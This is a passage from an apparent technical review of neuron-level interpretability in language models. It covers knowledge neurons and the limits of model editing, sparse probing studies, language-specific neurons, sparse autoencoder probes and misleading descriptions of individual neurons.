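Their later experiments don't have this problem. They used four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and five editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much unexplained, but the traced effect explained at most a further 3.2%. It explained the most in an artificial task that copied the conditions of causal tracing, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer from a noisy subject. The pattern also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset,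 and when they located facts by setting vectors to zero.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some happen to, and that an edit elsewhere can override their contribution. They add that this would be surprising, since later layers depend on the output of earlier ones. They still see value in causal tracing for showing where information about a fact travels in the model, but they consider that a different question from where to intervene.

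Hase and colleagues studied layers rather than single neurons, but the lesson also applies to Dai's evidence. Changing an answer by editing certain neurons does not show that those neurons stored it, because an edit elsewhere might have changed it just as well. Dai's comparison with random neurons did not rule this out.

### The same search finds neurons for grammar

Dai's procedure looks for the neurons that most affect one word in one kind of sentence, and the word doesn't have to state a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied it to grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. Their main test had 1,000 pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", in which the model has to choose between "this", "that", "these" and "those".

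The team used nearly the same settings as Dai's and ran the search for each of 283 determiner-noun pairs, placing each pair in 1,000 different sentences.

In BERT, one neuron in layer 9 appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". A neuron in layer 10 did the reverse, though less consistently. It appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% with "that" according to the main text, but 88% and 81% according to a fuller list in the appendix. The team set aside a third neuron, in layer 11, which appeared in at least 90% of the singular combinations but also in 3% of the combinations with "these", where it was very strong. Suppressing it did not have a clean effect on singular words.

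Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "two", "both", "several", "various" and other plural words that had not been used to find it, and raised the probability of most singular ones. Suppressing the singular neuron had roughly the opposite effect, but weaker. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a comparable imbalance in verb agreement, where removing plural features from a small model changed its verbs more reliably than removing singular ones.

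The plural neuron also affected words that have no grammatical number. Suppressing it significantly lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before plurals but is also correct before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Any", "all" and "unified" shifted similarly, though less. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of agreement. That description is fair, but almost any component that helps a model predict the next word would reflect such frequencies. The result is stronger evidence against the neuron encoding a grammatical rule than against it being about plurals.

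Like the factual neurons, the neurons for grammatical number lay in the upper layers of BERT. Niu and colleagues also measured how consistently the same neurons appeared across prompts, and the results for facts and grammar fell in the same range. But the determiner test was their cleanest case. When the missing word was the noun instead ("that grocery store", not "that grocery stores"), their appendix lists more than twenty BERT neurons for singular and more than twenty for plural.

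These results suggest that the search finds neurons that strongly favour one group of words over another, rather than facts in particular. A city's name after "the capital of" would be one example of this.

For grammar, the neurons seldom determine which word BERT prefers. Before the edit, BERT gave the grammatical word a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in every determiner pair. After the edit, this preference flipped in 5.2% of pairs. In three related tests, between 2.0% and 2.7% flipped.

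Niu and colleagues cite measurements from *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), in which Yao, Wang and colleagues tested the knowledge-neuron method on two models and two datasets. Reliability, the share of edits after which the model gave the requested new answer, ranged from 1.66% (GPT-J on CounterFact) to 47.86%. These results depend both on whether the search found the right neurons and on whether adding a word's embedding to their output weights is a good way to change an answer. Dai and colleagues developed the method for BERT, so some of the failures in other models may come from the editing method. Even so, the storage claim loses its most direct support, because editing the supposed location mostly failed to replace the fact.

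### What an edit carries over to

ROME does much better on reliability, so Niu and colleagues asked whether its edits behave like changes to a fact. Earlier work had mostly checked that an edit survived a simple rewording of the prompt. Yao and colleagues had also tested an edit's consequences. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should then give Boston instead of Dublin as the city where they studied. Editing methods passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for rewordings.

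Niu and colleagues added two requirements. For one-to-one relations, an edit should also work in reverse, so a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should answer "Canada" when asked what Rome is the capital of. An edit should also hold when a word is replaced by a synonym. After they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". They built larger datasets for both requirements and tested GPT-2 XL and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. ROME changed the original answer in 96% to 100% of cases, but its scores on reversal and synonyms were much lower.

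The edits to grammar were also narrow. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to use "is" instead of "are" after "The authors", the model still gave "The pilots" a plural verb. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

These failures are compatible with storage in the sense of a lookup from one phrase to another, but they rule out the stronger idea that an edit changes what a model holds to be true about Canada. ROME finds its key from the activations at the last token of the subject, so "toothache" and "tooth pain" give different keys, and an edit made for one need not affect the other. Meng and colleagues had also said that edits work in only one direction, so a sentence starting from Seattle and one starting from the Space Needle need separate edits. A lookup that works in one direction can still store facts, as a phone book sorted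 by name stores numbers but is useless for finding a number's owner.

The Canada example is also weaker than the teeth example. Rome is the capital of Italy, so a model that continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" would be right both before and after the edit.

Niu and colleagues also repeated the causal tracing. For grammar, they could not distinguish an early step in the MLP layers from a later one in attention, and many individual facts did not show this division either. They agreed with Hase and colleagues that the traces are a poor guide to editing, but rejected the suggestion that understanding mechanisms better may not help people change a model's behaviour. They thought the mistake was looking only at MLP layers.

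### Neurons that change with the wording

Neither Hase's nor Niu's group measured directly whether the same neurons appear for different phrasings of one fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, did this in GPT-2, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and Llama 3 with eight billion. They ran Dai's attribution method and two later variants on each paraphrase in ParaRel separately. Each fact then received a consistency score:

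$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one paraphrase}}{\text{number of neurons found for any paraphrase}}.$$

If three paraphrases give the sets {A, B}, {A, C} and {D}, only one of the four neurons, A, appears twice, so the score is 0.25. A stricter score that counted only neurons found for every paraphrase would be zero. Chen and colleagues chose the looser score to reduce the effect of search errors.

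Chen and colleagues divided the facts into consistent and inconsistent at a fixed threshold. All three methods placed the same 42% of facts below it in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3. These percentages depend on the threshold, and one chosen automatically from the data gave 53%, 70% and 70%. With Dai's method in Llama 3, the inconsistent facts averaged a score of 0.03, and those counted as consistent averaged only 0.16. Even in the second group, about five of every six neurons belonged to a single phrasing.

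Some of this could be noise, since a neuron just above the cut-off for one paraphrase may fall just below it for another. To check, the team erased the neurons' weights in Llama 3, and the table shows the results. Scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The last column gives the rise in perplexity on ordinary text.

| Facts and neurons erased | Success on the original query | Success on paraphrases | Unrelated facts preserved | Rise in perplexity |
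|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons from one query | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons from one query | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons from all queries | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing one query's neurons left the model able to answer nearly every paraphrase. Erasing the neurons for all the paraphrases disrupted more paraphrases but also damaged the model's performance on unrelated facts and ordinary text. Erasing the neurons found with a query disrupted the answer to that same query only about a third of the time. The results fit the influence claim if it is applied to one sentence at a time. Chen and colleagues say that for most facts the neurons are specific to the query.

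They also examined how the query could determine which neurons respond. Reducing the highest attention scores lowered the activations of the query's own knowledge neurons but had little effect on neurons for other paraphrases or on randomly chosen neurons. They conclude that attention selects the neurons that express a fact. Some effect was bound to appear, because MLP neurons read a residual stream to which attention layers have added information, so the selectivity is more informative than the effect itself.

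One experiment in the same paper, however, suggests that even the facts Chen and colleagues called inconsistent have some neurons in common across wordings. They chose neurons whose activation was high on average across a fact's paraphrases and varied little between them. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing these neurons raised success on paraphrases from 0.04 to 0.30. The score for preserving unrelated facts was 0.88, and perplexity rose 9%. But the edit still failed on most paraphrases, and choosing neurons this way is closer to the refinement step that Dai and colleagues used from the start than to finding a new kind of neuron.

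### Redundant sets of neurons

A defender of the storage claim could reply that a model may keep several copies of a fact, so suppressing one would leave the answer intact and low flip rates would be weak evidence against storage. Much of the same team had reported evidence for this a year earlier in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023). They described pairs of neurons in which suppressing either one hardly changes the answer's probability but suppressing both lowers it sharply. They called these degenerate knowledge neurons, after a biological term for different structures that can do the same job.

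To find these pairs, the team took the knowledge neurons for a fact and kept those they could suppress alone without harm. They then suppressed every pair of these neurons and recorded the pairs that caused a large drop. Testing larger groups would have taken too long, because the number of possible groups doubles with every extra neuron. They found such pairs in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, which suggests that the pairs are not simply one neuron for each language.

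Either neuron may still help with other facts, so deleting one is not necessarily safe. The two neurons also need not each hold a copy of the fact. A model turns scores into probabilities with a function that flattens out near 1, and this alone can produce such pairs. Suppose the correct word has a single rival and leads it by a score of 6, with two neurons contributing 3 each to the lead. The correct word's probability is 0.998. Removing one neuron cuts the lead to 3 and the probability only to 0.953, but removing both cuts the lead to zero and the probability to 0.5. The two neurons would satisfy the definition even if one favoured all African cities and the other all capitals.

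The search also probably misses some of the redundancy, because it starts from neurons that an attribution method has already selected, and Dai's original formula would miss a neuron with a perfect backup. Failed suppression is therefore weak evidence against storage. But redundancy does not support the claim that about four neurons hold a fact, because if a fact has many partial copies, the set that stores it is larger than the one the search returns. In Llama 3, the larger sets also affected much else.

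### Neurons shared across languages, images and relations

The 2023 paper also has the best evidence that some knowledge neurons respond to more than a particular phrasing. Chen and colleagues searched for neurons linked to the same fact in both English and Chinese, and found them mainly in the last one or two layers of the multilingual models. They divided the change in the intended fact's probability by the change in an unrelated fact's, and added the results for suppressing and strengthening the neurons. On Chinese queries in multilingual BERT, editing the shared neurons scored 7.2, against 2.3 for editing the neurons found in English. Since the Chinese and English answers are usually different tokens, the shared neurons probably do more than favour one word.

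On English queries the gain was small, 2.4 against 2.1, and editing the two languages' neurons one after the other did better than either, at 3.8. The measure also tracks shifts in probability rather than changed answers. The results support the claim that these neurons influence predictions across languages for some facts.

Work on newer kinds of model has also so far claimed only that the neurons influence output. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, studied MiniGPT-4, which feeds image features into Llama 2. They used an image-editing model to remove an object from a photograph, looked for the neurons whose activations changed most, and filtered those by gradient. Adding noise to the remaining neurons tended to remove the object from the model's caption while leaving other objects in place. In one caption,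 "a large, dark-haired man" replaced a brown bear on a rocky outcrop.

The test covered only 90 images, all chosen so that the caption mentioned the object before the removal but not after. Sato and Takagi did not ask the model about bears in any other way, so the neurons may affect which word the model picks for a shape in a picture without storing anything it has learned about bears.

The best-supported claim among these results is about relations, not individual facts. Dai had already found that facts with the same relation shared more neurons, and that erasing the common ones mainly hurt predictions for that relation. A fact-checking test in Chen's 2023 paper gives further support, although it was designed for another purpose. For each relation, the team used some of the queries to find degenerate neurons and kept those that came up often. On the remaining queries, they labelled a statement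 true if these neurons were active enough.

Using the neurons to judge whether statements were true gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) of 0.535 in BERT, against 0.460 for the model's own judgement. In GPT-2 the scores were 0.415 and 0.021. The GPT-2 comparison overstates the neurons' advantage, because the model on its own accepted practically every statement as true. Still, the neurons carried some information about facts that had not been used to select them. That would be possible if a neuron responded to a relation, or to the kind of answer the relation calls for, but not if it stored a single fact.

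## Sparse probing for features held by one or a few neurons (from 2023)

Sparse probing starts from a property of the text, such as being in French, and looks for the few neurons whose activations best predict it, whereas searches for knowledge neurons start from one answer and look for the neurons that change its probability. Claims from sparse probing are easier to test, because researchers can check a supposed French neuron against millions of tokens in French and other languages. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to over 100 properties, which it calls features.

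The study used seven models from Pythia, a family trained by the research group EleutherAI on the same data in the same order. They range from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. The features came in ten collections: the natural language of a text, the programming language of a source file, the kind of document, parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, word forms such as tense, plain-text properties such as capital letters, particular compound words, elements of scientific papers such as titles and fractions, and facts about people.

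### Choosing k neurons out of thousands

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use the activations of only $k$ neurons. Let $a_i$ be the list of a layer's activations on example $i$, and let the label $y_i$ be $+1$ if the example has the feature and $-1$ if it does not. The probe multiplies the activations by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and predicts the feature if the total is positive. In its exact form, training the probe means solving

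$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w \cdot a_i + b)\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert_0 \le k.$$

The sum penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, the term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, and $\lVert w \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero weights. Limiting that count makes an otherwise easy problem hard, because one has to find the best set of neurons. A layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, which gives about 730 billion possible sets of three.

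Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts for choosing neurons. The simplest takes each neuron's average activation on examples with the feature, subtracts its average on examples without it, and keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest differences. Another scores neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A third trains an ordinary probe on all the neurons and keeps those with the largest weights. The team then trained a new probe on the chosen neurons.

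They scored the probes by F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right and recall $R$ is the share of true cases it finds. The table gives F1 on new text, at the best layer for each feature, averaged over models and features.

| Way of choosing the neurons | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
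| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of an ordinary probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact solver | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The shortcut that needs the least computation does about as well as the exact solver, but to save time, the team let the solver choose only among the 50 neurons with the largest difference in averages and stopped it after a minute, a limit it often reached. Eight randomly chosen neurons score 0.755, perhaps partly because the team had already narrowed each layer to 1,024 promising neurons. A probe's score therefore means little without a baseline.

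How the score grows with $k$ is a first indication of how a model represents a feature. A score close to 1 for a single neuron, with little gain from adding more, suggests a dedicated neuron, while a score that starts low and keeps rising suggests a feature distributed over many. Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for falsehood by probing on true and false endings to factual statements. Probes on single neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% at the best layer. The researchers suspected that even these probes had detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

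A score that rises as neurons are added is ambiguous, however. If a model has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, a probe for living female footballers will do badly with one neuron and well with three, although each neuron has a clear meaning. An athlete feature might instead be a collection of neurons for different sports. Researchers can recognise that arrangement because only one of those neurons should be active for a given athlete. This check doesn't work for the footballers, since all three neurons are active together. A high score for one neuron also doesn't show that it is the only one for that feature, because a second neuron with the same information adds nothing to the probe and the search leaves it out.

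### Compound words in the early layers

Tokenisers split phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors" into separate tokens, though the phrases mean something quite different from their parts. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such phrases. For each, they collected 2,000 short texts that ended in the phrase, 4,000 that ended in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended in a different word followed by its second word. A neuron that separated the first group from the other two had to respond to the combination.

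Many single neurons did so almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responded to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". Of its 20 strongest activations in ten billion tokens, 16 were on German words beginning "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those 20 examples would have missed almost everything else the neuron responds to.

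Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Suppose three neurons all respond to "social security" with strength 1. One also responds to "prime factors", another to "blood pressure" and the third to "credit card". Their activations sum to 3 on "social security" and to 1 on each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 2 separates "social security" from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed, although each was sometimes more active on something else. Phrases suit this scheme because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, which avoids the interference that arises in superposition when two features are present at once.

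To check that individual neurons mattered as units, the team compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. The neurons predicted the phrases better than the mixtures did.

They also looked for a trace of superposition in the weights. In an idealised version, $n$ features that never occur together sit evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$, and the model recovers each with a ReLU and a bias $b$. The reading should be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for its neighbours, which requires

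$$\alpha^2\big(1 - \cos(2\pi/n)\big) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2 \cos(2\pi/n).$$

As the number of features rises from five to 100, $\alpha^2$ grows from about 1.4 to about 507 and $b$ falls from about $-0.4$ to about $-506$, so packing in more features takes larger weights and a more negative bias. In all the Pythia models, the product of a neuron's bias and the length of its input weight vector was strikingly different in the early layers than in later ones, as this reasoning predicts. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. However, the calculation assumes one neuron per feature, and they acknowledge that something other than superposition could produce the pattern.

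*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* showed that several polysemantic neurons can together identify a phrase more reliably than any of them alone, and called this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. The paper did not count the model's features. It inferred that there are more features than neurons because models can recognise an enormous number of phrases and names.

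### Context neurons in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues expected features that describe a whole passage, such as "this is French", to be the most likely to have dedicated neurons, because these features apply to most of a text's tokens and help predict all of them. They averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and trained probes to predict the passage's language, programming language or the kind of document it came from. They then recorded the best neurons' activations on every token, to rule out neurons that responded only to, say, French nouns.

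Sparse probing revealed neurons that were each active almost only on one kind of text, such as French, code in the programming language Go, or documents from the US patent office. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model was active on it only in Go. Knowing the context helps a model interpret an ambiguous token. Similar neurons also recur in models trained from different random seeds.

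Ablating the French neuron in the smallest model (setting it to zero) raised the loss, the prediction error that training reduces, by an average of 8% on French passages and barely changed it on others. In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model may have several French neurons or represent French in some other way, and ablating one neuron isn't enough to tell which.

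The neurons do not match their features exactly. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons are inactive in comments. The French data came from European Parliament proceedings, so a probe could have found a neuron for parliamentary style, although the wider checks make this less likely. Gurnee and colleagues say proving a neuron monosemantic is extremely difficult, because a rare second meaning might turn up only after searching billions of tokens.

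On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models, but this varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a few neurons as models grew. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words, and some simple text properties were easiest to predict in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns rarer features but can also split a common feature into several. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model.

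### How a probe can mislead

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, had already identified two problems with using probes to study individual neurons. One was that researchers typically trained a probe to rank neurons by their relevance to an attribute such as tense, then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did with only the top neurons. A high score could therefore come from a good ranking or from a good probe. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the residual stream in multilingual BERT and XLM-R, so their results apply to the probing method rather than to MLP neurons.

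Antverg and Belinkov evaluated rankings and probes separately by pairing each ranking with each probe, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In about half of them, one of the probes did better with random or even the lowest-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. The probe that did better on average had also partly memorised which words had which label. Probes that use only a few neurons can memorise less, which is one of the advantages Gurnee and colleagues claim for theirs.

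The other problem is that a model may encode information without using it. Antverg and Belinkov set the highest-ranked coordinates to zero and found that about 400 of 768 in layer 2 could go without affecting the model's predictions. They then tried shifting coordinates towards their average value for a different label. If $q(z)$ is the average vector for words with label $z$, and $z'$ is the new label, they replaced coordinate $h_j$ with

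$$h_j + \alpha_j\big(q(z')_j - q(z)_j\big),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is larger for coordinates that rank higher. Shifting 50 coordinates for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49% of the predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 coordinates to zero made 1% wrong and produced none of the intended errors. The ranking that worked best in these interventions used only the differences in averages between labels, though it had usually come behind the other two in the probing tests. Good prediction and actual use overlapped only partly.

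Gurnee and colleagues found the same gap in MLP neurons. Some neurons predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, but ablating them one at a time barely affected the model's ability to answer questions about those facts. The model may have computed the fact earlier, or other neurons may also have supplied it.

A neuron can also track something that is only correlated with the label. A probe may find a neuron for anything political if the dataset contrasts politicians' names with other people's, or a neuron for people if it contrasts them with random words. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to pick out players of particular sports. When they averaged the neurons' activations for each word in the vocabulary, most responded to anything about the sport, and the ice-hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada.

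Test scores can also overstate how specific a neuron is to a rare feature, because the feature usually makes up a much larger share of the test set than of ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of title tokens and 1% of other tokens. In a test with 100 tokens of each kind, its precision is 99% and its F1 is 0.94. In ordinary text with 100 title tokens among 100,000, the neuron is active on 90 title tokens and 999 others, so its precision is about 8%. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case, a neuron for the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. Less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

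High precision does not imply high recall either. In the largest Pythia model, one neuron was active on most verbs and few other words, but never on passive verbs. Another was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, though each might match some category that is useful for predicting text.

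### A German neuron through training

During training, too, neurons can predict a feature without the model relying on them. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) trained probes on single neurons to distinguish German from English at successive checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the smallest Pythia model. In all, 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point, mostly around checkpoint 10, and most had lost the ability by checkpoint 15. Replacing these neurons' activations with their average on English text usually made no noticeable difference to the model's predictions in either language.

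The exception was neuron 669 in layer 3, which detected German with an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20 but by over 10% at checkpoint 100, although its ability to detect German hardly changed between those checkpoints.

Quirke and colleagues then tested how the neuron affected the model's predictions. To isolate its direct effect, they ablated it but gave every later layer the activations from a normal run. To isolate its indirect effect, they let later layers respond to the ablation while leaving the neuron's own output intact. The neuron directly raised the scores of common German words. It also had an indirect effect by supporting later-layer neurons that recognised common three-token German sequences and were active only when the German neuron was too.

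By about checkpoint 10, the model had learned to predict these sequences without relying on the German neuron. By the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on them. The team had chosen 189 sequences on which the neuron had a large indirect effect, so the result doesn't show how many others depend on it. The model didn't predict the sequences much better after it came to depend on the neuron, so the reason for the change is unclear. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the change reduces false alarms, because neurons that detect German phrases would otherwise respond weakly to similar text in other languages.

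### Language-specific neurons in larger models

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons like these in larger models, mainly Llama 2 and the multilingual BLOOM, without training probes. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of up to seven languages through each model and recorded how often each neuron was active. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron is active, they rescaled these shares into $p'_k$, which add up to 1, and computed

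$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k.$$

The name stands for language activation probability entropy. A low score means that the neuron is active mostly in one or two languages.

With three languages, a neuron active on 80% of tokens in one and 10% in each of the others scores 0.64, while a neuron equally active in all three scores 1.10. But a neuron active on 80% of tokens in two languages and none in the third scores 0.69, almost as low as the first. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method therefore counts some shared neurons as language-specific. Shares of 8%, 1% and 1% also give 0.64, so Tang and colleagues required a neuron to be active often in at least one language. In Llama 2's gated neurons, "active" means only that the gate is above zero. The measure ignores the size of the activation and whether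 the neuron adds or subtracts its output weights.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the team selected the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons, about 23,000 of 2.29 million. That total mostly reflects the cutoff, so the distribution across languages and layers is more informative. English had 836 neurons, while the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each. The second layer contained about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 about 100 each, and the last four more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that early layers convert each language into a shared representation and that the last layers convert that representation back into words.

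They then set each language's neurons to zero, which worsened next-word prediction mainly in that language. The table shows some of the scores, from 1 to 10, that GPT-4 gave the 70-billion-parameter model's answers to open-ended questions.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 2.99 |
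| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 2.56 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 2.74 |

The neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but "language-specific" is too strong a name for some of them. Removing the French neurons lowered the Spanish score almost as much as removing the Spanish neurons did. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish score slightly more than the Vietnamese score, even though the two languages are unrelated.

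Some of the neurons may respond to a writing system rather than a language. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, and the two languages share many characters. When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, an answer about climbing Everest came out in Traditional characters mixed with English. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by applying LAPE to neurons and SAE features.

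Turning up a language's neurons works well for getting answers in that language. Llama 2 often replies in English to questions in other languages. Raising the neurons' activation to its usual level for the question's language increased the share of answers in the right language from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 87% to 99% for Chinese. Answer quality rose for five of the six languages and fell slightly for Vietnamese.

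Later attempts to use the neurons to improve a model's abilities have been less successful. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), neither changing the activations nor fine-tuning the neurons meaningfully improved performance on tasks in other languages. Setting the neurons to zero did not significantly harm performance on those tasks either, whereas Tang and colleagues found that it damaged free-form answers. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), amplifying the neurons again steered the output language but improved task performance modestly or not at all, and amplifying another language's neurons usually made performance worse.

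*Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports better transfer between languages from blending new activations with the existing ones instead of overwriting them. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) may help explain why the simpler interventions give disappointing results. It describes neurons that move a model's internal vectors between language-specific representations and a shared one. Many of these neurons are not specific to any language, so a search for language-specific neurons would miss them.

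### Autoencoder probes against simple baselines

If features are spread over polysemantic neurons, the directions that an SAE learns might make better inputs for a sparse probe than neurons do. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE latents with the whole residual stream, so their study does not show whether latents beat MLP neurons. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players, and trained probes mainly on Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The SAE probes used the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained directly on the residual stream.

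The team imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each task, picks the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on fresh test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best one on each task would have favoured them unfairly. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options would slightly lower average performance. SAE probes also gave no meaningful gain when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, they often did worse than logistic regression.

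One failure involved "living room", which was also one of Gurnee's compound words. An SAE latent identified English texts containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) When the team tested the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active in English and completely inactive in French. Its published description, "mentions of living rooms", did not mention this.

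Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset. They used each latent's highest activation over all the tokens of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest activation, SAE probes outperformed the baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. This fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues take this as a reason to put as much effort into the baselines as into the new method.

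SAE latents did make it easy to notice faults in the data. One latent that helped distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's responded mainly to punctuation, and the team found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They also found this fault by running an ordinary logistic regression probe over other text. In a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent was active on sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labelled grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression had also revealed the errors, but on the mislabelled sentences the single latent was more accurate than either that probe or one using 128 latents.

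## Written descriptions of single neurons and their accuracy (from 2021)

A probe finds neurons only for properties that a researcher thought to test. One can also start from a neuron, read the texts that activate it most strongly and write down what they have in common, as the graduate students in Geva's study did for 160 neurons. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 do both the reading and the writing. Researchers at Google had already shown in 2021 that descriptions made this way can easily be wrong.

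### One neuron on four datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base, drawn from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. The Quora sentences that most strongly activated a unit they call neuron 221 asked about the meaning of a song by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash or Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the most strongly activating sentences began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who had looked only at the Quora sentences would have concluded that the neuron responds to song titles.

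The team then checked how common this was. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the sentences with the highest activations for a neuron, those with the highest activations for a random direction, or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the random samples. Across the four collections, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

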